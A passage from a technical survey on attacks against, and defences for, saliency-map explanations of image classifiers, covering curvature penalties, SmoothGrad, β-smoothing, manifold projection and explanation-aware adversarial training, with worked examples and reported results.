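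A large D is also not always visible. Suppose the heatmap for y is (4, 2, 2) and the heatmap for y′ is (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the class scores are 8 and 2 and the bound is 3. An attack that turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (2.5, 1.25, 1.25) changes the scores to 4 and 5 and flips the class. D is 3.5, consistent with the bound. But once software rescales each heatmap to the same range, all four look identical. They would also count as equal explanations under Noppel and Wressnegger's free scaling factor. The theorem therefore limits explanation-preserving attacks on raw scores but does not establish whether a dermatologist would see a change. She would also need the unaltered photograph to compute D.

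Boopathy and colleagues used the measure mainly for training. A defender does not know which class the attacker will aim for, so they replaced the second term of D with a sum over all wrong classes, weighted by the probability the model gives each class on the attacked input. Training then minimises

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + 0.01 · D̃(x, x̃) ]

where D̃ is this modified measure. In the variant called Int, the inner attack maximises D̃. In Int2, it maximises the prediction loss. Neither variant trains the classifier to label attacked inputs correctly, as ordinary adversarial training does, because L is computed on the clean input.

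The table gives accuracy on 200 test images per dataset under a 200-step PGD attack. The training radius was 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, clean | 0.3 | 0.4 | CIFAR-10, clean | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 98% | 89% | 0% | 72% | 17% | 8.5% |
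| Int with the true class only | 97.5% | 12.5% | 8% | 68.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 95% | 79% | 14% | 73.5% | 27% | 21% |
| Int2 | 95% | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69% | 29% | 22% |
| Int2 with an added adversarial loss | 95.5% | 84% | 62% | 68% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

Penalising changes in explanations clearly made predictions more robust, and most of the benefit disappeared when the penalty covered only the true class. That result is better evidence for the two-class argument than the theorem is. It is less clear whether Int is better than ordinary adversarial training. At the training radius, Int was worse on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10, and it was better on MNIST only against stronger attacks. With 200 images, a figure near 27% has a sampling error of about six points either way. Accuracy kept falling as the attacks became larger and took more steps, which is some evidence that the defence did not merely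 obscure the gradients PGD uses.

Explanations also became more stable. Boopathy and colleagues ran a prediction-preserving attack and measured the rank correlation between the original and attacked heatmaps. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the correlation was 0.14 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.35 after Int2. On a subset of ImageNet at 8/255, the figures were 0.88 and 0.95.

The accuracy figures also show how often the joint requirement fails. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on at least 55% of test images after ordinary adversarial training, and on at least 34.5% in the most robust of these networks. On each of those images, the attacker can mount at least one of an explanation-preserving attack and a dual attack.

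### Measuring both failures

Most evaluations of explanation robustness look only at inputs that keep their class. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, also measure how well an explanation survives a change of class. They compare heatmaps by Pearson correlation, and treat a correlation below 0.4 as a different explanation and one above 0.6 as a preserved explanation. The range in between counts as undecided. An input within δ of x is a failure if it has

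- the same class as x and a correlation below 0.4, or
- another class and a correlation above 0.6.

Prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attackers want these outcomes. A dual attack that pushes the correlation below 0.4 does not count as either failure.

A genetic algorithm searches for the worst case. It keeps a population of 1,000 perturbed images and, for 500 rounds, recombines the more successful ones and adds random changes. It uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works for LIME and SHAP. On CIFAR-10, it found a mean squared change in the explanation about 72 times as large as random sampling did with the same number of samples, so random tests can greatly understate what an attacker can achieve.

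The table shows averages over 100 images for networks with standard and ordinary adversarial training. A robust system would have a high number in the third column and a low one in the fourth. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Lowest correlation with the class kept | Highest correlation with the class changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | standard | 0.06 | 0.93 |
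| MNIST | adversarial | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| CelebA | standard | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | adversarial | 0.55 | 0.81 |

On the standard networks, the search could keep the class while making the explanation almost unrelated to the original, or change the class while keeping the explanation nearly intact. Adversarial training improved all six figures, but on CIFAR-10 and CelebA it did little to make the explanation change when the class did. The search usually failed to change the class on those networks, so 0.80 and 0.81 describe, at best, the exceptions where it succeeded. A gradient attack might find more of them.

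Huang and colleagues also estimate how likely each failure is when x̃ is a random point within δ. Ordinary sampling would almost never hit such rare events, so they use subset simulation. This method defines a series of increasingly rare events, each of which happens in about a tenth of the cases where the previous one did, and multiplies the estimated probabilities. For a typical image on the standard MNIST network, the probability was about 2% for the first failure and about 2 in 10¹⁴ for the second. Yet the genetic search found inputs with a changed class and an average correlation of 0.93.

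They also compared explanation methods on MNIST. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients resisted the first failure best, but no method was best against both. They suggest that averaging gradients along a path makes these methods return similar heatmaps for nearby inputs even when the class has changed. The methods differed less clearly on the second failure than on the first, so this is only mild evidence that the definitions conflict.

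In one case, a stable explanation does protect the prediction. If h is the gradient of the classifier's margin g, and Loc|Lip holds around x with constant K, a result that Huang and colleagues prove gives

|g(x̃) − g(x)| ≤ ‖h(x)‖ · δ + ½ · K · δ²

If the margin at x is larger than the right-hand side, no attacker can change the class within δ. For the two-feature classifier with K = 100 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.019. The guarantee therefore covers (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.5, but not (0.01, 0). The argument works only with the raw gradient, because rescaling a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 hides how steep the margin is.

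### The explanation as an alarm

If an attack on the prediction disturbs the explanation, a detector might recognise the attack from the heatmap. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) proposes *X-Ensemble*, a system that relies on this. Several sub-detectors, each using a different explanation method, classify an input as adversarial or not, and another model combines their outputs. A separate component then uses explanations to turn a detected adversarial input back into a harmless one. The tests covered three image datasets and five types of adversarial example.

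Such a detector works only if the attacker leaves a recognisable trace in the heatmap. An explanation-preserving attacker tries to remove that trace, and even a prediction-only attacker may leave little, as in the ECG experiment where PGD disturbed the explanation no more than noise did. Noppel and Wressnegger predict, without measurements, that attackers who know how fragile explanations are could easily evade detectors that depend on them. They also predict, again without measurements, that detectors using other signs, such as unusual activations inside the network, will work about as well against explanation-aware attacks as against prediction-only ones.

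Zhang and colleagues suggest showing several explanation methods side by side. Each method captures only part of the model's behaviour, so an attack that fools one may fail against another. To test this, they built attacks against one method and measured how far the heatmaps of other methods moved. An attack aimed at Mask, which searches for the image regions that the prediction depends on, moved Mask's own heatmap by an L1 distance of 0.09. It moved the heatmap of RTS, a separate network trained to produce heatmaps, by 0.74, compared with 0.22 for a PGD attack aimed only at the prediction.

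Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly between methods, but their results are mixed. An attack aimed at class activation mapping, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM, changed the explanations from all three other methods less than PGD did. An attack on one method can therefore be harder to detect with the others. They did not test the ensemble itself, and they identify two open problems with it. The methods may disagree on harmless images, which makes it hard to tell an attack from ordinary disagreement. An attacker who knows the ensemble can also target all its methods, as with averaged heatmaps.

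Their second proposal, adversarial interpretation distillation, trains the explanation method to react to attacks. For each training input x, they construct an explanation-preserving attack x̃ and add the term −‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖₁ to the loss. Minimising this term pushes the two heatmaps apart, much as change on flip requires. The technique applies only to explanation methods that are trained, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on RTS. The retrained version reacted more strongly to random noise that caused misclassifications. Explanation-preserving attacks no longer reproduced the original heatmap, while heatmaps for harmless images stayed almost the same.

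That is a promising result for one explanation method against the kind of attack used in its training. Relying on it means assuming that future attacks will be of that kind, and a different search might find prediction flips that do not change the retrained method's heatmap. A dual attacker might even benefit, because the training rewards heatmaps that change. Users see only one heatmap, with no clean version to compare it to, so a large change helps them only if the new heatmap looks suspicious by itself.

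With all these alarms, the absence of a disturbance counts as a sign of safety. Wang and colleagues conclude from their attacks on time-series classifiers that a stable explanation is a misleading proxy for a robust decision, and they call for evaluations that test the prediction and the explanation together.

### The constant explanation

An explanation method that returns the same heatmap for every input explains nothing, yet it satisfies all twelve definitions in the hierarchy, with ε = 0 and K = 0. Setting aside the strictest definitions, as Noppel and Wressnegger do, does not solve this problem, because the constant heatmap also satisfies the weakest one.

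One reply is that developers do not choose h freely. If h is the gradient of a class score, it is constant only if the score is linear in the input, and a linear classifier would usually be too inaccurate for photographs. This reply does not cover methods such as RTS, where a separate network produces the heatmap and could learn to return the same one for every image.

Another option is to require axioms as well as robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger recommend stating proofs in terms of axioms such as completeness, so that a proof applies to every method that satisfies them. Completeness excludes a constant explanation, because the relevance scores must add up to a class score that varies between inputs. But a method that assigns the whole class score to the top left pixel and zero to the rest still satisfies completeness, and after rescaling it produces the same useless heatmap for every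 input with a positive class score.

Measuring the second failure, as Huang and colleagues do, also detects a constant heatmap if the classifier has adversarial examples, because the heatmap after a flip has a correlation of 1 with the original and every flip counts as a failure. If no flip is possible within δ, the constant heatmap passes both this test and the joint requirement. A system with one fixed heatmap per class can do better. Its explanations never change within a class and always change on a flip, but they only repeat the label as a picture.

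A developer therefore needs a separate test of whether the explanation describes the model, such as the deletion test that Warnecke and colleagues used. Deleting the pixels that a fixed heatmap marks as most relevant should lower the class score no more reliably than deleting any other fixed set of pixels. The developer should run the test on both attacked and clean inputs.

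## Curvature, and defences that smooth the model or the explanation

A gradient-based explanation depends on the slope of the class score, and the slope can change sharply while the score stays almost the same. A wave with amplitude A and frequency ω has slopes of up to Aω and second derivatives of up to Aω². The wave in the two-feature classifier has A = 0.01 and ω = 100, so its slope reaches 1 and the explanation's rate of change reaches 100. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, which such small waves hardly affect. A developer can train a network with fewer of these waves, or keep the network and smooth its explanations.

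### The curvature of a surface of constant output

In their 2019 attack, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the network's output almost constant, so the attacked image lies close to the surface of inputs with the same class score as the original. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction can change only as fast as the surface bends.

Their bound uses the gradient scaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇s(x)/‖∇s(x)‖. At any point, the surface may bend faster in some directions than in others. Its principal curvatures are the rates of bending along a set of perpendicular directions, which includes the direction of fastest bending. Let κ be the largest principal curvature in the region, ignoring its sign, and ℓ the length of the shortest path along the surface from x to x̃. For a network built from Softplus functions with parameter β,

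‖n(x) − n(x̃)‖ ≤ κ · ℓ ≤ β · C · ℓ

where C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that the gradient never gets shorter than some positive minimum, because a short gradient changes direction easily.

In the two-feature classifier, the surface is the wavy curve x₁ = c − sin(100·x₂)/100, with κ = 100. The path along it from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 0.0314 is about 0.038 long, so the first inequality allows a change of 3.8. The actual change is 1.41. Two unit vectors can never be more than 2 apart, so the bound is correct but does not restrict the attacker here.

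This theorem covers only the simple gradient, not Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, although the attack worked on both. It also applies only to pairs of inputs with exactly the same score. Taking absolute values and keeping the largest colour channel cannot increase the distance between two gradients, so the bound still holds after those steps, but it may not hold after rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. The theorem gives no finite bound for ReLU networks, because a ReLU is the limit of Softplus as β goes to infinity.

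### A bound along any path

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the requirement that the score stay constant. They use the Hessian H(x), the matrix of all second derivatives of the score, which determines how the gradient changes with each small step. Adding up these changes along a path p(t) from x to x̃ gives

‖∇s(x) − ∇s(x̃)‖ ≤ ∫ ‖H(p(t))‖ · ‖p′(t)‖ dt ≤ H* · length of the path

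where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and H* is its largest value. On a straight path, the length is at most δ, so H* serves as a Lipschitz constant K. For the two-feature classifier and the same move in x₂, the integral is exactly 2, the true change in the unscaled gradient. The cruder limit H* · length is 3.14.

This bound applies to the raw gradient of any score that has second derivatives. It also applies to gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and a short calculation extends it to Integrated Gradients. If no pixel differs from the baseline by more than 1 and no gradient entry exceeds G, an attack that moves the input a Euclidean distance of at most δ changes Integrated Gradients by at most (H*/2 + G)·δ.

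For a fully connected Softplus network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, Dombrowski and colleagues prove

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σₘ ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖

with m running from 1 to L. The limit falls with smaller β and smaller weights, but it is far too large to use as a guarantee. With six layers of norm 5 and β = 10, it exceeds 600 million, while the Hessian norms they measured in trained networks were mostly below a few hundred.

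They also prove a version for ReLU networks, in which the gradient changes only at kinks. If P is the product of the layers' norms and a path of constant output crosses N kinks, the squared change in the gradient is at most N·P². But the gradient of such a network is never longer than P, so any two gradients differ by at most 2P, and the squared change is at most 4P². The theorem's bound is therefore no tighter than this limit when the path crosses four or more kinks.

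Smaller weights also shrink the gradient. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten divides both the gradient and the Hessian by ten, so the heatmap looks the same once rescaled. A defence helps the person reading the heatmap only if the Hessian shrinks more than the gradient, so experiments need a measure that ignores scale, such as Pearson correlation.

### Softplus for the explanation only

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions and computes the explanation on a copy that replaces each ReLU with Softplus. They recommend a β of about 1. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, like the simple gradient, and needs no retraining.

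The earlier example, s(x) = min(x, 1), equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x). When the input moves from 0.9 to 1.1, the explanation changes by 1 with ReLU, but by only 0.46 in the smoothed copy with β = 10 and 0.05 with β = 1. However, the copy also gives different scores. At x = 1, where the true score is 1, it gives 0.93 with β = 10 and 0.31 with β = 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues first computed smoothed explanations for images that had been attacked without accounting for smoothing, and recovered heatmaps close to the originals. They then ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed explanations. The heatmaps resembled their targets less than without smoothing, even though the images were changed at least as much. But for five of the six explanation methods, the attack on the smoothed version used fewer and smaller steps. For the simple gradient, it ran for 500 steps instead of 1,500, at a quarter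 of the learning rate. The shorter attack may have been adequate, because a smooth function may be easier to optimise, but a longer one might have reduced the measured benefit of smoothing.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show how much the two networks can differ. When they replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, its explanations became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on the ten-class dataset Imagenette fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. A larger β would change the network less, but at the β they used, a β-smoothed heatmap would have explained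 a function that could not classify the images.

### Training a network with less curvature

Training with Softplus from the start avoids this mismatch, because the network that makes the predictions is also the one being explained. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this together with two changes to the training.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The Hessian penalty adds a term to the training loss:

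L + ζ · Σₓ ‖H(x)‖²

where ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses an exact Hessian penalty as a baseline, but only on three tabular datasets for this reason. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the norm from random vectors v with standard normal entries, using

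‖H‖² = E[ ‖Hv‖² ]

The product Hv is the gradient of the single number v·∇s(x), so each estimate takes only one more backward pass than the gradient itself.

A network with a small β can still have high curvature, because its weights can compensate. Dividing the first layer's weights by ten, multiplying the last layer's by ten and adjusting the biases lets a network with β = 10 compute exactly the same function as one with β = 1. Training with a small β could rescale the weights the other way and restore the curvature that the small β was meant to remove. This did not happen in the experiments, where weight norms stayed about the same for every β.

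The table shows some results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the gradient heatmaps of an image before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty ζ | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | ReLU | none | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.6% | 0.45 |
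| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| none | Softplus, β = 10 | none | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| none | Softplus, β = 1 | none | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| none | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| none | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻² | 80.1% | 0.94 |
| 0.005 | Softplus, β = 0.5 | none | 77.6% | 0.85 |

The Hessian penalty gave the best trade-off, raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 at the same accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend combining all three measures. But with β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶, a weight decay of 0.0005 did not make the heatmaps more stable, since the correlation was 0.73 with and without it. Weight decay did improve accuracy, and no network without it exceeded 86.5%.

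Training a network with all three measures also helped explanation methods that the theory does not cover, raising the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

These experiments used random noise instead of an attacker. Huang and colleagues' genetic search showed that random noise can miss most of the danger, so a correlation of 0.84 under noise is weak evidence about the worst case.

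### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

The Frobenius norm counts curvature in every direction, but an attacker needs only the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. To a first approximation, the largest change in the gradient within Euclidean distance δ is δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. Wang and colleagues' Smooth Surface Regularization penalises this value.

Second derivatives of a ReLU network's class scores are zero wherever they exist, so the method uses the Hessian of the training loss. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the C class scores, and p the list of class probabilities. Within a linear piece of the network, the cross-entropy loss has the Hessian

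H = J (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Jᵀ

For CIFAR-10, this matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10 × 10 matrix, which takes little compute to analyse.

The formula leaves out the kinks in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps. In any direction u, the curvature uᵀHu equals the variance of the class scores' slopes in that direction, weighted by p. If the network gives one class a probability close to 1, this variance is close to zero, even if the gradient jumps sharply at a nearby kink. The penalty can still help indirectly, by making the class gradients smaller or more alike, but it does not measure the kinks that cause the jumps in the network's explanations.

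Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 50-step attacks that optimise through the explanation. They summarised the cosine distances by the area under the curve described earlier. The curve spans three doublings of δ, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, so dividing the area by three gives an average distance. Under the top-k attack, this average for the gradient multiplied by the input fell from 0.23 with standard training to 0.15 with the penalty. Under a targeted attack, it fell from 0.24 to 0.14. Ordinary adversarial training reached 0.18 and 0.16, respectively. An epoch took 0.18 hours with the penalty, which reached 81.2% training accuracy, and 0.24 hours with adversarial training, which reached 82.9%.

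### A comparison under attack from 2026

Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked several of these defences in the same way. They propose using a larger learning rate instead of an extra loss term. Training with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply in the weights. Curvature in the weights is related to curvature in the inputs, because any small change to an input has the same effect on the first layer as some change to that layer's weights. Their proof that larger steps reduce input curvature assumes that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio of activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

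Sensitivity in the table measures how far an attacker can turn the gradient. It is the distance between the gradients before and after the attack, each scaled to length 1, with a deduction if the network's outputs change. Its maximum is about 2. Without the deduction, 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
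| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Training ResNet-50 with Softplus was as effective against an optimising attacker as the earlier noise tests had suggested, but it lowered accuracy by about two points. The gradient penalty was equally effective and improved accuracy, but training took about four times as long. The larger learning rate gave nearly the same result without the extra training time. The transformer already had little sensitivity to reduce after standard training.

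The attack may have underestimated the sensitivity of the ReLU networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities, which have nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so they attack the network without a Softplus copy. As with the eigenvalue penalty, those derivatives reflect only the changing class probabilities and contain no information about nearby kinks. An attacker who optimises on a Softplus copy would also get information about the kinks.

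Their results also do not hold for explanations made from a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. With standard attention, larger learning rates tended to make these explanations more sensitive.

### Averaging the gradient over noise

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and averages its gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

h(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇s(x + vᵢ)

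where each vᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As N grows, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred score, s̄(x) = E[s(x + v)]. The cost grows with N, which is typically between 10 and 50.

In the two-feature classifier, the noise leaves the first score at 1 and turns the second into

E[ cos(100·(x₂ + v₂)) ] = exp(−(100σ)²/2) · cos(100·x₂)

With σ = 0.02, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The largest change an attacker can cause falls from 2 to 0.27, and the Lipschitz constant K falls from 100 to about 14. With σ = 0.01, the largest change is still 1.21, while with σ = 0.03 it is 0.02. Noise works well here because the wave is short, but it would hardly affect a wave much longer than σ.

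Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2F/σ² on all inputs, where F is the largest absolute value of the score. For a class probability, F is 1, so with σ = 0.02 the bound is 5,000, which is too large to be useful. Limiting the change in the explanation to 0.1 within a radius of 0.032 requires a bound of about 3. To get that bound, σ would have to be about 0.82, which is most of the pixel range. A later section covers more specific certificates based on random noise.

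Their comparison with the simple gradient has a gap. They claim that if the score changes at most L times as fast as the input, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most proportional to L. The two-feature classifier is a counterexample. If its wave is sin(ω·x₂)/ω, then L is about 1.41 for every ω, while the gradient's Lipschitz constant is ω. The proof divides by the distance between x and the worst nearby input, and that distance can be arbitrarily small. Their conclusion that SmoothGrad must have the better bound above a certain noise level depends on this step.

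They also tested uniform noise, drawn from a fixed range around each input, and attacked both forms of averaging directly. For the top-k attack, the table shows their areas converted to average cosine distances, as before.

| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple gradient | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Uniform noise | 0.22 | 0.14 |

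Averaging roughly halved the damage on ImageNet but made little difference on CIFAR-10. For uniform noise, this may be due to the radius, which was 20% of the pixel range on ImageNet but only 4/255 on CIFAR-10. In the two-feature classifier, averaging over independent uniform noise of radius r multiplies the wave by sin(100r)/(100r), which is 0.05 at the ImageNet radius and 0.64 at the CIFAR-10 radius.

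In their 2019 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked SmoothGrad directly, using 1,500 steps for the gradient version. SmoothGrad resisted about as well as β-smoothing. They also prove that the two methods coincide for a network with a single ReLU unit if the noise has a suitable bell-shaped distribution.

### What the averaged gradient describes

SmoothGrad explains the blurred score, but the clinic's classifier uses the unblurred one. Whether this makes the explanation worse depends on the size of the input changes whose effects it is meant to predict. At (0.5, 0), the simple gradient is (1, 1), while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.02 gives (1, 0.14).

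| Increase in x₂ | Actual change in margin | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0314 | 0.0000 | 0.0314 | 0.0043 |

The gradient accurately describes how the deployed model responds to tiny input changes, so users who want to know that need the gradient. SmoothGrad is more accurate for changes about as large as the noise it adds, and users who want to know whether a feature matters overall may prefer it.

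*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports a similar trade-off on MNIST. Infidelity is the error in using an explanation to predict how the model's output changes when the input is perturbed. As the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the explanations became steadily less sensitive to input changes. Infidelity first fell and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both measures, but further smoothing made the explanations more stable and less faithful.

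Smoothing the explanation also leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before, and can hide the attack. The earlier PGD attack from (0.02, 0) to (0.005, −0.015) flips the class and changes the second score of the simple gradient from 1 to 0.07, which someone watching the explanation would notice. Under SmoothGrad with σ = 0.02, the same attack changes that score only from 0.14 to 0.01, so an attacker who targets only the prediction leaves the explanation almost unchanged.

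### Surrogates fitted to noisy copies

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network near one input. C-LIME, a variant for continuous features, queries the network on copies with Gaussian noise instead of grey segments, and fits a constant a and a coefficient vector b by minimising

E[ (s(x + v) − a − b·v)² ]

The best coefficients are b = E[v · s(x + v)]/σ². Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian noise, shows that this equals E[∇s(x + v)], which is SmoothGrad. With enough samples, C-LIME therefore has SmoothGrad's stability and describes the same blurred score, but needs only query access to the model.

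*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) tests both methods on three datasets. For each test input, it measures the largest L1 distance between the input's explanation and those of ten random neighbours. As the number of samples grew, this distance approached zero for both methods, and SmoothGrad came close to zero with as few as 200. But the neighbours were not chosen by an attacker, and they differed from the input by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the explanations averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy copies around an input and its neighbour therefore came from almost the same region, so close agreement was likely.

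Another approach changes how the developer fits the surrogate. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, use adversarial training to build LIME- and SHAP-style explanations that withstand input perturbations and shifts in the data. Such a surrogate can be stable because it is less sensitive than the network it describes, so a developer should also check how closely it matches the network on attacked inputs.

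### Averaging several explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen scale the heatmaps of J explanation methods so that each adds up to 1, then average them. If an attacker moves only one heatmap, by a distance D, the average moves by only D/J. The benefit shrinks if one perturbation moves several heatmaps, which is likely for methods that use the same gradients. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 200 ImageNet images, attacks aimed only at the simple gradient also changed Integrated Gradients heatmaps, and changed them more than SmoothGrad heatmaps.

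Rieger and Hansen support averaging with an identity from statistics. If a true explanation exists and each method's squared error is measured against it, the methods' average error equals the error of the averaged heatmap plus the variance between methods. The averaged heatmap's error is therefore no greater than the methods' average error, though the averaged heatmap is not necessarily as accurate as the best method. The identity does not involve an attacker.

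A deletion test on image segments measured faithfulness, with a higher score meaning that the output fell faster. On five ImageNet networks, the averaged heatmap scored between 76.7 and 86.6. It beat each individual method on four of the networks and tied with the best one on ResNet-50. Averaging therefore did not make the explanation less faithful to the deployed model, and unlike β-smoothing, it did not alter the network.

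Their attack tests include an attacker who knows all the methods and their weights in the average, and optimises the image against that average. They report that averaged explanations were much more robust than single ones. A second version of the defence, which divides the average at each pixel by the disagreement between methods, scored slightly higher on faithfulness. They left it out of the attack tests because its formula makes optimisation difficult. This may hinder a simple gradient attack, but it does not show that a patient attacker would fail.

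### Projecting the explanation onto the data manifold

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers often model them as lying on a curved, lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any chosen derivatives perpendicular to the surface. A dishonest developer can therefore train a model to change its gradients while keeping its outputs the same on all real data, and so produce almost any gradient heatmap.

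The proposed defence keeps only the part of the explanation that runs along the surface. If the columns of T are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface's flat approximation at x, then

h_proj(x) = T Tᵀ h(x)

In the two-feature classifier, suppose all real data have x₂ = 0. The only direction along the data is then (1, 0), so the projection turns every explanation into (1, 0). An attacker who changes x₂ can no longer affect the explanation. If real data vary in both features, the projection removes nothing and the attack works as before.

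The defence targets manipulated models, and its effect on perturbed inputs is less certain. An attacked image usually lies slightly off the surface, so the developer must choose which nearby point's directions to use, and an attacker can try to influence that choice. Estimating the directions also takes a lot of computation for data as large as ImageNet. The appropriate test would be an attack optimised through both the estimate and the projection.

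The projected heatmap may or may not describe the deployed model, depending on the inputs the model will receive. On natural photographs, the part perpendicular to the surface has almost no effect on the prediction, and removing it leaves a cleaner explanation. But the network does respond to perpendicular changes, and adversarial perturbations can exploit this. The dermatologist would then see a stable heatmap that does not show the directions in which the classifier is easiest to fool.

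## Defences that train on perturbed inputs

Unlike the smoothing methods and curvature penalties, adversarial training searches for the perturbation an attacker would choose. Its ordinary form corrects only the prediction, but developers can extend it to correct the explanation too.

### An attack loss and a training loss

Hahnemann and colleagues distinguish two losses, which PGD training treats as one. The attack loss A determines which perturbed input the search looks for, and the training loss T determines how the network's parameters θ change in response. For each training image x with label y, the developer uses PGD to approximate

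x̃ = argmax over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ of A(θ, x, x′, y)

and then takes a step on θ that lowers T(θ, x, x̃, y).

An explanation term can enter A, T or both. For A, the developer can reverse the sign of any of the attacker's objectives, because the attacker minimised them. For T, the developer adds a distance between h(x̃) and a reference explanation.

Adding an explanation term to A alone achieves little. For example, a prediction-preserving attack produces an image with a false heatmap and the correct label. If T measures only label error, it is already small for this image, so the training step barely changes the network. Adding the term to T alone can help, as in the Int2 variant of Boopathy and colleagues, but it then penalises explanations only at inputs that fool the prediction, and the explanation may change more at other inputs.

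The two parts of A also need balancing. If the attack maximises the cross-entropy of the correct label, that cross-entropy grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong class, and it outweighs the explanation term. Hahnemann and colleagues instead aim for the wrong class with the highest probability. They tested this on undefended networks, with a dual attack whose target heatmap was a square. The share of heatmaps that came close enough to the square rose from 23% to 99%.

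### The cost of an explanation term

Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate that adversarial training is about four times slower than standard training. An explanation term slows training further, because the attack must differentiate the explanation with respect to the image, and the training step must differentiate it with respect to the model's parameters θ. If the explanation is a gradient, both steps need second derivatives.

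Integrated Gradients increases the computation further, because developers approximate its integral by a sum of gradients. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used ten gradients per attack step and 40 attack steps on MNIST. The attack alone therefore required computing 400 gradients for each training image and differentiating each of them again. In PGD training, a 40-step attack needs 40 gradients per image and no second derivatives.

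Attacks on explanations also take more steps. When Hahnemann and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM, robust accuracy levelled off quickly, but the heatmaps kept getting closer to the target for at least 200 steps. The researchers used seven steps for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, a small convolutional network, one epoch took 91 to 96 seconds with the ordinary methods and 589 to 607 seconds with their explanation-aware versions.

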